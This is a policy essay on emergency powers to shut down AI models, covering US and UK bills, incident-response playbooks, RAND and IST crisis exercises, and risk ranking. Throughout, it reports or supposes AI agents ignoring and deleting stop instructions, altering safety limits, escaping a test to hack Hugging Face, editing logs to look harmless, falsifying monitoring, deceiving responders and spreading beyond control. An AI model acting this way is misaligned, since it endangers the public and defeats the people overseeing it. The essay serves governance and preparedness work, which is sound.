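- A model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

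*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text also covers much less serious incidents. It requires harm only for the incidents it defines by deaths or damage. An AI customer-service agent that concealed one mistake from its monitor would seem to cause a covered incident.

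Under the bill, the department would respond more slowly to deliberate misuse. A model that helps terrorists make a pathogen may obey their every instruction and hide nothing. The department might have to wait until ten people had died, unless it argued that the model was pursuing a goal its developer never intended.

Incidents also count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face, so the bill might not cover even the attack that preceded it. The department could argue that a test is no longer controlled once it reaches someone else's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a court could side with the company. Congress could fix this by limiting the exception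 to tests that stay inside their intended environment.

The power applies to companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The model must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. CISA would update these definitions every year. As written, they would probably exclude the mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario and the company that leases it the machines. They would cover the developer, but it could not stop the agent.

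### One incident from evidence to appeal

Suppose the bill has become law and CISA has written the necessary rules. A developer earns $3 billion a year from one model. Gas pipeline companies use it to run maintenance agents, and 300 hospitals use it to check drug doses.

On the morning of Monday 5 April 2027, engineers at a pipeline company notice that the agents have raised the maximum permitted gas pressure. They tell the agents to stop, but the agents delete the instruction and carry on. The engineers disconnect them by hand and phone CISA. The developer has not noticed, and even if it had, the bill would give it 15 days to report.

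CISA subpoenas the developer's logs and finds that the agents have changed the limits at four other companies. This can count as a covered incident under the bill even though nobody has died, because the agents interfered with an instruction to stop and altered safety restrictions without permission. The homeland security secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, as the bill requires, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.

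This step depends on what the developer happened to record. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state AI laws do not specify what evidence developers must keep. Under the bill, the duty to preserve a model's weights and activity data begins only with the shutdown order.

At 8 p.m. the secretary signs an order. The secretary could shut down the whole model, but the bill requires action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The order therefore requires the developer to stop every agent connected to a pipeline and leave the hospitals' dose checker running. The developer must do this as soon as practicable, notify affected users where it can, and confirm to the department that it has finished. CISA then verifies the shutdown through an audit, activity data or an inspection. Congress receives a report, although the bill sets no deadline.

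The developer believes the pipeline companies' settings are at fault. It has until 8 p.m. on Wednesday to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the agents stay off in the meantime. If it files at the deadline, the secretary has until the following Monday evening, 12 April, to decide, and the request counts as refused if there is no answer by then. The developer also has until 4 June to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review the order.

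The bill sets no deadline for the court, and the order has no expiry date. A mistaken order could last for months unless the secretary lifted it or the court suspended it.

If the developer had refused to obey the order, the department could have fined it up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing. It could also have asked the attorney general to seek a court order, which would probably have been quicker. The maximum fine is more than twice what this developer earns in a day. For a company with annual revenue of $73 billion, it would be a tenth of a day's revenue, and the company might pay it while fighting the order in court.

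### California's plan and the federal bills

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including a kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The recommendations that followed on 18 November would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Companies would have to develop verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

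The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). A developer that cooperates therefore keeps control of the shutdown, and it usually knows best how to stop its own model without breaking other things. But officials could lose hours deciding whether a slow or partial response amounts to a refusal. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut down a model, which would at least show in advance whether an order could work.

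SB 53 includes no shutdown power, so these recommendations need new legislation. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly after taking office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI developers, urged Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers instead of waiting.

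On 19 November, a day after California's proposal appeared, Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of the federal SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, with civil penalties for violations. States could adopt stronger protections. The sponsors were still asking experts to comment on the text.

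The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, was also updated that week. Under the July version, the commerce secretary could suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the technology policy newsletter Policy Gradients. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, according to a summary from Trahan's office (2026). Wilful violations would be criminal. Because this power covers development and requires only a risk of harm, the secretary could use it on an unreleased model before the model hurt anyone. The Kill Switch Act probably doesn't cover unreleased models, since it applies to models that companies offer to others.

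Anthropic had shown lawmakers a draft bill of its own by October. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), relaying a Politico report, said the draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge before blocking a model. The model would have to pose a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's controls.

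| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Review | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (UK) | An acute AI security incident | The government | For a bill to settle | For a bill to settle | For a bill to settle |
| Sobel amendment (UK) | "Catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security | Secretary of state | A data centre reopens after reducing the risk and starting monitoring | High Court | None reported |
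| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | A covered incident has occurred | Homeland security secretary, after consultation | No expiry date | Reconsideration by the secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | Up to $20 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (US) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Apparently until the risk has passed | Expedited hearing, then federal courts | Up to $10 million per violation per day; criminal if wilful |
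| Anthropic's draft (US) | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | For the judge to settle | The judge rules before any order | None reported |
| California's recommendations | An emergency in which a company refuses to act | State officials | For legislation to settle | For legislation to settle | For legislation to settle |

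Federal and state proposals for emergency powers could conflict. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September, which would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If Congress passed it in that form, California's shutdown power might never be used. If both governments had the power, one might order a model shut down while the other wanted it kept running for hospitals, and someone would have to decide which government took precedence.

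### Abuse of power

A government that can shut down a model in an emergency can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. The Kill Switch Act is open to this objection because the homeland security secretary investigates the incident, decides whether the Act covers it, rules on the first appeal and sets the fine. The triggers are also so broad that a hostile secretary could probably find a covered incident at any large developer. For example, during the British government's tests in July 2026, an agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Similar behaviour in a product on sale would qualify.

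The requirement of proportionality, the report to Congress and the right to go to court do limit the power, but a company could lose most of its customers before a court ruled. The FRONTIER Act gives better protection by making the secretary justify the order at an early hearing.

Anthropic's draft requires the government to go to a judge first, which protects companies most but takes longer. Federal judges can issue emergency orders within a day when the evidence is clear. But under the draft, the evidence comes from outside evaluators, who assess developers periodically and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. That timetable suits a decision about whether to release a model but is far too slow for an attack in progress. The draft would also prevent other federal agencies from suspending a model under its framework.

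A sensible compromise would let an official act at once but make the order lapse after about a week unless a judge confirmed it. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act works similarly, but requires approval from Parliament instead of a judge.

Companies could still face arbitrary orders if these bills were rejected, because the government already restricts models by other means. The export controls of June 2026 required no hearing. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a "de facto" licensing system for AI models, based on a framework the Trump administration had not published. A law with a stated trigger and a right of appeal might restrain a president more than the present arrangements do, if it replaced them. The FRONTIER Act would partly replace them, because federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only under that Act.

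### Vague triggers

Critics also object that nobody can know in advance what counts as an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement that officials would have to interpret under pressure. The governor's announcement does not define "emergency" more precisely, although Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that California's full report contains detailed guidance on emergency shutdown powers.

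Anthropic's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is numerical but still requires judgement, because it applies to harm that has not happened yet and an official has to forecast it. A threshold for harm already done is easier to apply, but officials would have to wait until people had died or been seriously injured before acting.

The Kill Switch Act usefully names behaviour that an engineer could look for in a log, such as ignoring an instruction to stop, but a single small deception would meet the same test as a month of sabotage. Congress could require more evidence for more drastic orders. Suspicious behaviour alone would justify demanding records or suspending a few accounts, while a full shutdown would also require evidence that people were in danger. The bill already requires CISA to consider graded measures of this kind when it writes its rules on companies' technical capability.

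Colgan and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that a capable AI could deceive or persuade the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, or falsify the monitoring they rely on. If it falsified the developer's logs, a trigger that depends entirely on those logs would never be met. Officials should also be able to act on evidence from victims and network operators, and nothing in the Kill Switch Act prevents this.

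### Hospitals and others who depend on the model

Shutting down a widely used model could itself hurt people. If the secretary in the pipeline example had switched off the whole model, 300 hospitals would have lost their dose checker that night. Pharmacists at some hospitals would have caught errors by hand, but those at others might have been out of practice. In June 2026, a narrow order about foreigners cut off every user of two Anthropic models because the company had no precise way to carry it out.

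The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this objection. When CISA writes its rules, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A company must tell affected users about an order where it can.

However, the bill requires the order to be proportionate only to the incident, and does not expressly require the secretary to weigh the harm a shutdown would do. Adding that duty would take one sentence, and it would push officials to find out beforehand which hospitals and utilities depend on which models. An earlier version of the model is also a poor backup if it shares the fault that caused the order.

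Bureau of AI advises companies to document how they would disable each important system, how long that would take and what else would stop working. Hospitals could do the same for models they buy. A government can use its shutdown power more freely when users are better prepared to go a day without a model.

### Models abroad and models with open weights

An American order works best against an American company, which can usually switch off its own service worldwide. It is much less effective once a model has copied itself to machines in another country. The Kill Switch Act would let the department investigate abroad, consistent with applicable law, but a foreign data centre could ignore its orders. British ministers could close data centres in Britain and block British users, but a frontier model run by an American company would keep running elsewhere.

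Even within one country, a rogue system can be hard to find. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the sites where the system could run are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites where it was trained. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself faster than officials can find it. The authority to order a shutdown is therefore most useful early, or against a model too large to move easily.

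No order can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Lieu argued for the Kill Switch Act in August by pointing to hacking by advanced closed-weight models, which are the kind the bill fits. CISA would have to consider how companies release weights when it updated the bill's definitions. But the bill might not cover a group that gave a model away, because the group might not earn $500 million from it. The bill also exempts companies that offer a model only for non-commercial use.

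Governments could still ask or order download sites to remove the model and large cloud companies to stop hosting it. These steps would keep it from new users and make it harder to run thousands of copies at once, which could help a good deal against a cyberattack. They would do almost nothing to stop a small group that had already downloaded the model and needed only advice on making a pathogen.

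## Response playbooks and what crisis exercises have found

A legal power to shut down a model helps only if officials know when to use it, whom to call and what to do after the shutdown. Emergency services write such steps in playbooks. Much of the published work on responding to AI loss of control comes from researchers and still consists of outlines and frameworks.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a July report from the research organisation RAND, organises its advice around detection, escalation and containment. In October 2025, Boudreaux and colleagues, also at RAND, published an outline for response planning. According to Gruetzemacher, the outline argues that planning is urgent and focuses on the institutions and governance a response would need. Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026 begins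 at containment and leaves detection and verification to others.

Together these works suggest a sequence: detect, confirm, escalate, contain, restore services and investigate. A cyber team would recognise most of it from the standard NIST cycle for computer security incidents. The steps are easiest to follow in the earlier example, in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud machines.

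### Detecting and confirming the incident

The developer is most likely to notice a hostile AI system first, because it runs the monitoring and holds the logs. Gruetzemacher thinks that, without much stronger regulation, only developers are likely to stop such a system before it spreads beyond one data centre. If the developer misses it, the cloud company might notice odd activity on the machines it rents out, or a victim might report an attack.

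Somani and colleagues find several weaknesses in detection. It depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Experts also disagree about which abilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs matter most. Because of this uncertainty, Apollo Research concentrates on factors outside the model, such as where it is deployed, which governments can check more easily than a model's hidden tendencies.

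*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts list behaviours that would signal trouble, then watch for evidence of them. The paper lists seven: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. All seven have already appeared in experiments or in real use, so a duty officer could not treat every sighting as an emergency. How often the behaviours occur, and whether several occur together, would be more informative than a single sighting.

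Somebody then has to confirm that the incident is real. The first signs of an AI emergency would probably look like a generic outage or security failure, according to *The Need for Crisis Preparedness as an Arm of AI Governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the example, a researcher might have put the model on the rented machines for a legitimate reason. The developer's engineers and the cloud company would have to find out whether a copy is running there and whether anyone controls it. A government testing body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could check their conclusion.

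Responders should act before they know why an AI system failed. Brennen (2026) warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that finding the cause can take weeks. Brennen, who works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, recommends that every AI system have a "short-term containment plan" before deployment. The plan sets out what to do with the system during those weeks.

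Brennen also wants organisations to decide in advance how they will choose between surveillance and interdiction. Watching an escaped model for a few hours might reveal where its other copies are, but it also gives the model more time to act. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took control of a research cluster between an alert and the shutdown. Unless responders can block the model's most dangerous actions while they watch, they should probably cut it off.

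### Escalating to government

Once the developer's duty officer has reported an incident to the government, an agency must decide whether it is an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in companies' published safety frameworks. They advise developers to write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

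The Institute for Security and Technology's six warning levels could supply such a trigger, but their wording needs revision. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more of the seven behaviours in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology identified three of the behaviours in the most serious British case: unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation. The agent had also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. These facts appear to match two of the four items listed for Level 4, yet the institute rated the case at Level 2. That may be right, since no harm followed. But it is unclear from the summary of the scale whether a case must meet all four conditions, which a duty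 officer would need to know during an incident.

Gruetzemacher suggests a different threshold, where a given level of containment is justified once the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage the containment would do. This gives ministers something to estimate, but an escaped model may have done no damage in its first hours, which may also be the best time to act. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on a few identifiable machines.

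Officials would do better to compare the cost of containment with the damage they expect if they do nothing. Suppose that cutting off part of a cloud would cost $2 billion, and that advisers see a one-in-ten chance of the model doing $50 billion of damage. The expected loss is $5 billion, so officials should cut it off. If the chance is one in fifty, the expected loss falls to $1 billion, and they should look for a narrower measure. Nobody could estimate the probability so precisely, but the calculation shows why ministers may have to act even when the incident will probably prove harmless.

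### Containing the system

Gruetzemacher divides containment into three classes by how much infrastructure it disrupts:

- **Class 0** affects at most one data centre. For example, the developer isolates the model and increases monitoring.
- **Class 1** restricts wider infrastructure, such as groups of data centres, networks or robots.
- **Class 2** shuts down power and production over a wide area.

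The developer or data centre operator can carry out Class 0 measures. Class 1 measures need the cooperation of cloud and network companies, and possibly an order from a government with the legal authority to give one. Only a country's highest political leaders could authorise Class 2 measures, which make sense only against a threat of terminal catastrophe because they would endanger so many people who rely on power, medicine and food deliveries. A playbook for mid-scale disasters should therefore concentrate on Classes 0 and 1.

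Officials might have little choice between narrow and broad restrictions. Gruetzemacher expects that once an agent has spread beyond one data centre, it will usually have spread to many, so the number of sites to restrict could jump suddenly. A minister who had just approved isolating one building might be asked an hour later to disconnect a region's cloud services.

The method also depends on whether the AI is working against the responders. An automatic circuit breaker suits the earlier example of runaway trading agents, because operators can reset it once the loop has ended. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could install such breakers now with little political difficulty, since nuclear plants and power grids already have similar mechanisms. If the agent is hostile, people authorise progressively stronger measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

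Responders who mistook a hostile agent for a glitch would reset the system and release it. If they made the opposite mistake, they might keep essential services offline for days. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not explain how to tell the two apart at the start.

Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to leave AI systems disconnected if the breaker itself is compromised. That is a sensible default for trading agents, but a hospital would need a practised manual alternative before adopting the same rule.

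An agent is much harder to contain once it has spread around the world. Vermeer, a RAND scientist, examined several technical options for stopping such an agent. He concluded that existing tools were unlikely to work reliably and that one country acting alone at short notice would probably not be enough.

### Restoring services and finding the cause

People will want their services back as soon as the incident seems to be over, but restoring everything at once could reactivate the dormant copies that Gruetzemacher warns about. A hostile agent could set the copies to restart when they detect that restrictions are easing.

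Gruetzemacher suggests restarting machines in a "safe mode", with limited functions, until technicians have checked them. Replacing the affected equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but few governments would accept the cost. Another proposal is to use a specialised AI to search for remaining copies. Vermeer considers this speculative and warns that people might lose control of that AI too.

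Operators would carry out most of the restoration, but government has to decide which services reconnect first, such as hospitals or payment systems. Stockpiles and backup power make restoration easier. They also help much earlier, because ministers are more likely to approve drastic containment if they know people can get through it. Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, although governments have not acted on that work.

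Restoring a system can destroy evidence that investigators from the developer and the government need. Wiping a machine may remove the agent, but it also removes the record of how the agent got there. Brennen recommends written rules for preserving affected systems and data and for recording who has handled them. In many cases, services would return before anyone knew the cause, but operators could reduce the resulting risk by giving the restored AI fewer permissions at first.

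### Why ordinary cyber playbooks are not enough

Responders to a typical cyber incident look for an intruder, but AI failures often don't involve one. According to Brennen, In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents found that 95 per cent were unintentional. Those incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before AI agents could carry out long attacks by themselves, so the share may have changed. Even so, a team trained to ask who got in and how could spend days looking for an intruder when the failure was unintentional.

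A capable AI agent can leave copies of itself behind, as ordinary malicious software can, but it might also deceive the responders searching for it, talk them out of deleting it, or persuade one of them to help. A playbook could require two people to approve any decision to spare or restart a suspect system, and ideally neither would have communicated with it.

Responders may also depend on the same models as everyone else. Hugging Face's investigators had to switch models when commercial ones refused to help them. The Institute for Security and Technology suspects that Hugging Face detected its intruder partly because it is an AI company with AI-based defences, which many victims would not have. If a widely used model were at fault, a defender's tools might share the fault, and an order to shut the model down could disable those tools during the incident. The reserve model that Hugging Face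 advises defenders to keep should therefore come from a different developer.

### RAND's rogue-agent exercise

RAND has tested how American officials might handle such a crisis in a series of exercises called Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In each exercise, 10 to 16 players spend two hours as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior group that recommends a response to the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players need no preparation and discuss options drawn up by their fictional staff.

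*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. The scenario opens after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, a toll near the lower bound of a mid-scale disaster. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second round, set a week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents, which do not communicate, have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

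In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed, and the responses were hard to combine because some meant mobilising against China and others required its help. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. If it was a rogue AI, the United States would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks.

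Players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures are probably the exercise's most useful result for a playbook, because officials could begin them before knowing who was responsible.

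The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports the emphasis on attribution. The attacker was unknown at first, but the attack turned out to come from a test at an American company, so the right response was to call that company.

Players in all four runs also wanted to shut down the infected machines without shutting down everything else. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable, whether the government could shut down only those machines, or what else would fail if it did. They moved towards more aggressive measures because they feared further attacks. In the second round, they asked for backups for critical infrastructure, a prearranged channel to Beijing and ways to attack the rogue agents.

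Two groups discussed the public's role but could not agree on it. Some players thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for recovery. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary communications, so the government might be unable to coordinate anything. The other groups may not have raised this because everyone playing was already in the same discussion.

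### The pandemic exercise and a race for AGI

The series' Viral Uplift scenario involved more people, with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts taking part across ten exercises (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*). In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

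The players' advice depended on whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or fundamentally changes them, and on whether it is better to restrict AI models or pursue particular groups. They gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which public health experts might have recommended without an AI scenario. This makes the recommendation safer, because spending on it would help in a natural epidemic even if AI-designed viruses never appeared.

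A third scenario, Two Moonshots, was about a race to develop AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. A playbook might prevent some of this improvisation by setting out a faster procedure beforehand, with limits on what officials can do under it.

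### The Institute for Security and Technology's exercises

The Institute for Security and Technology ran its first exercise on 8 April 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington for people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants played American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments including China. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company, then saw signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a hint that China might have developed AGI.

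The players had to decide how far to trust the intelligence, how to contain the system and what response would be proportionate. One of them, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. China's emergency guide and the American Super Intelligence Force came later, but his doubt still seems justified. That is a reason to write short playbooks that share common steps rather than a single comprehensive manual.

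The institute ran another exercise in June 2025, also about a loss-of-control incident at a frontier AI company. It concluded from the two exercises that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI models could do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that the exercises were meant to test a suspicion that policymakers knew much less about loss of control than AI researchers did, and that the exercises confirmed it.

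This conclusion is plausible but weakly supported. The April players studied the institute's research on AI risks before they began, and people at a technology symposium probably know more about AI than most officials. The real gap could therefore be wider. However, the institute's published accounts describe no test of what players knew, so its finding rests on the organisers' impressions.

### Exercises in 2026

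At a CSIS exercise in July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives discussed how to respond to simulated AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The exercise gave legislators some experience of decisions they might have to support or fund, though they would not run the response themselves. Because the attacker was a known foreign government, the exercise also avoided the question that troubled RAND's players most.

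It is unclear whether any government ran its own exercise on an AI disaster in 2026, since officials might keep one secret. CISA's June 2024 exercise is an example of what such an exercise can look like. According to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), more than 50 experts spent four hours on a security incident involving an AI system. They worked through how their own organisations would share information, which is closer to a real response than taking the role of a cabinet secretary.

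Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that AI companies have been rehearsing too. According to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which relayed the story, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have considered how the public and Washington might turn on them after a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that knocked out something like banking or the internet. A joint exercise with government would be more useful to the public if it began on the day of the attack, when the companies' engineers would be needed most.

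### How much these exercises can prove

A scenario's design can determine an exercise's findings. Smith and colleagues deliberately emphasised loss of control, although they write that it is unclear how it would occur. A story in which agents spread around the world will lead players to ask for international cooperation. The designers also told players after a week who was responsible, when real investigators might still have disagreed, so the exercise may have made attribution look easier than it would be.

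The exercises also had few players, and the groups were unlike a real Principals Committee. Across the four Robot Insurgency runs, current or former government principals and staff filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the other 33. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts and none had been a principal. Real principals would have had more information and larger staffs, but they would also have had careers to protect and rivalries with one another.

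The exercise recorded what players wanted, not how well they performed. Notetakers included needs that the discussion only implied, and RAND analysts later chose the main issues. Players could ask for secure communications, backup systems and means of counterattack without having to pay for them or choose among them. The results are best read as a list of questions that experienced people could not answer in two hours.

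Such a list is still useful. If former senior officials do not know how to stop one group of machines without stopping the rest, their successors may well face the same problem in a real crisis. The question came up in all four runs, which makes it less likely that one unusual group was responsible, although every group received almost the same story. Classified plans may contain some answers, but they would be of limited use in the first hours if senior officials had never heard of them.

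RAND intends to run the scenario again with additions, such as a tool that quickly identifies the attacker or a prepared playbook for players to criticise. Comparing groups with and without a tool would be an improvement, but with about a dozen players in each run, RAND would need many runs to detect a small or moderate effect.

Timed drills would provide evidence that discussion exercises cannot. A government could place harmless dummy programs on rented machines at several cloud companies, then ask duty staff to find and stop every copy without telling them where the programs are. Observers would record how many copies the staff missed and how many innocent customers they cut off. Repeating the drill without the usual phone lines and AI tools would show how much the response depends on them.

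## Choosing which capabilities to build when the next disaster cannot be predicted

Exercises and drills can show a government that it lacks many things, from backup phone lines to technicians who can find one program among millions of rented machines. It can't pay for all of them. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. Capability-based planning, a method from defence and homeland security, instead starts with many different crises and looks for abilities that would help in a large share of them.

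### Influenza and COVID-19

Pandemic influenza topped the UK's public risk register from 2008 to 2020. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry, quotes a 2018 briefing for a new health secretary. Officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent a year, based on three in the twentieth century, and the worst case at 750,000 deaths. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 deaths a year. That overstates the expected toll, since most pandemics fall short of the worst case, but it shows why influenza ranked so high.

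The planners described each risk with a single "reasonable worst-case scenario", and they had only two for infectious disease. In the 2019 assessment, they assumed that an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people and that an outbreak of any other new disease would kill 200. They based the second figure on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. Neither scenario covered a new non-influenza virus that spread nationwide.

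COVID-19 was such a virus, and Mengesha and colleagues add that the plans had not anticipated that people without symptoms would spread it. The planners had also assumed that mass illness was unavoidable, so they gave little thought to large-scale testing, tracing and isolation. Ministers virtually abandoned the government's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, as soon as they had to use it. The risk assessments had repeatedly mentioned a national plan for SARS, but the inquiry never received one when it asked, and doubts that it existed.

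Ranking influenza first was defensible, although many people cite this episode as a failure of ranking. Hallett writes that influenza was, and remains, the greatest pandemic risk. The mistake was to use one scenario to represent every pandemic, even though SARS and a related disease, MERS, had made a large coronavirus outbreak foreseeable. The episode is therefore better evidence for planning with more scenarios than for ignoring likelihood. Hallett recommends giving likelihood less weight but still considering it.

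Planning for more scenarios takes more resources, however. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments, told the inquiry that her unit lacked the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. British pandemic planning now covers all five routes of transmission, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), but the government still publishes only one worst case for each risk.

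### Why AI risks are hard to rank

Suppose three advisers estimate the chance of an escaped model doing $50 billion of damage in a given year, and their answers are 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The expected loss then ranges from $50 million to $5 billion a year, so the same risk could rank near the top of a risk register or well below ordinary flooding. Disagreement this wide is realistic, since experts' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive also differ by orders of magnitude.

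A register may also omit such a risk. Britain's 2019 assessment excluded any event with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next one to two years. Officials can check the estimated probability of a flood against decades of records, but they would have to guess the probability of an escaped AI model, and a low enough guess would remove that scenario from the register.

The United States is nevertheless moving towards ranking risks. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, argues that preparing for all hazards together has reached its limit. It calls on officials to quantify risks, use a National Risk Register and avoid "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". The president ordered the register's creation in March 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*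 (2025).

A good argument for this approach is that a planner who can invent any scenario can justify any purchase. But someone has to decide which scenarios are speculative. A month after the strategy appeared, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a scenario many officials would probably have called speculative in June.

### What happened when 12 of 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks

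After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security used capability-based planning to decide what emergency services should be able to do. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, described the process in July 2005. The department started with 15 scenarios and listed more than 1,600 tasks they would require. It picked out about 300 critical tasks and identified 36 capabilities that covered them, such as evacuating people and restoring power and water.

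Twelve of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks, and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Mengesha and colleagues warn that this choice skewed the list of capabilities towards terrorism. GAO's analysis suggests the effect was modest, since 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to every kind of emergency. A city evacuates people in much the same way whether a bomb or an accident caused the explosion. The bias was greatest in prevention, where all five capabilities concerned terrorism.

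The spending was much more lopsided, with almost three-quarters of the department's 2005 grant money for emergency services going to programmes focused on terrorism. The scenarios only partly explain this, because Congress and a presidential directive had already made terrorism the priority. However, the department had not ranked the scenarios by risk, and GAO could not tell how the department would decide which gaps to fill first.

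### The method for AI crises

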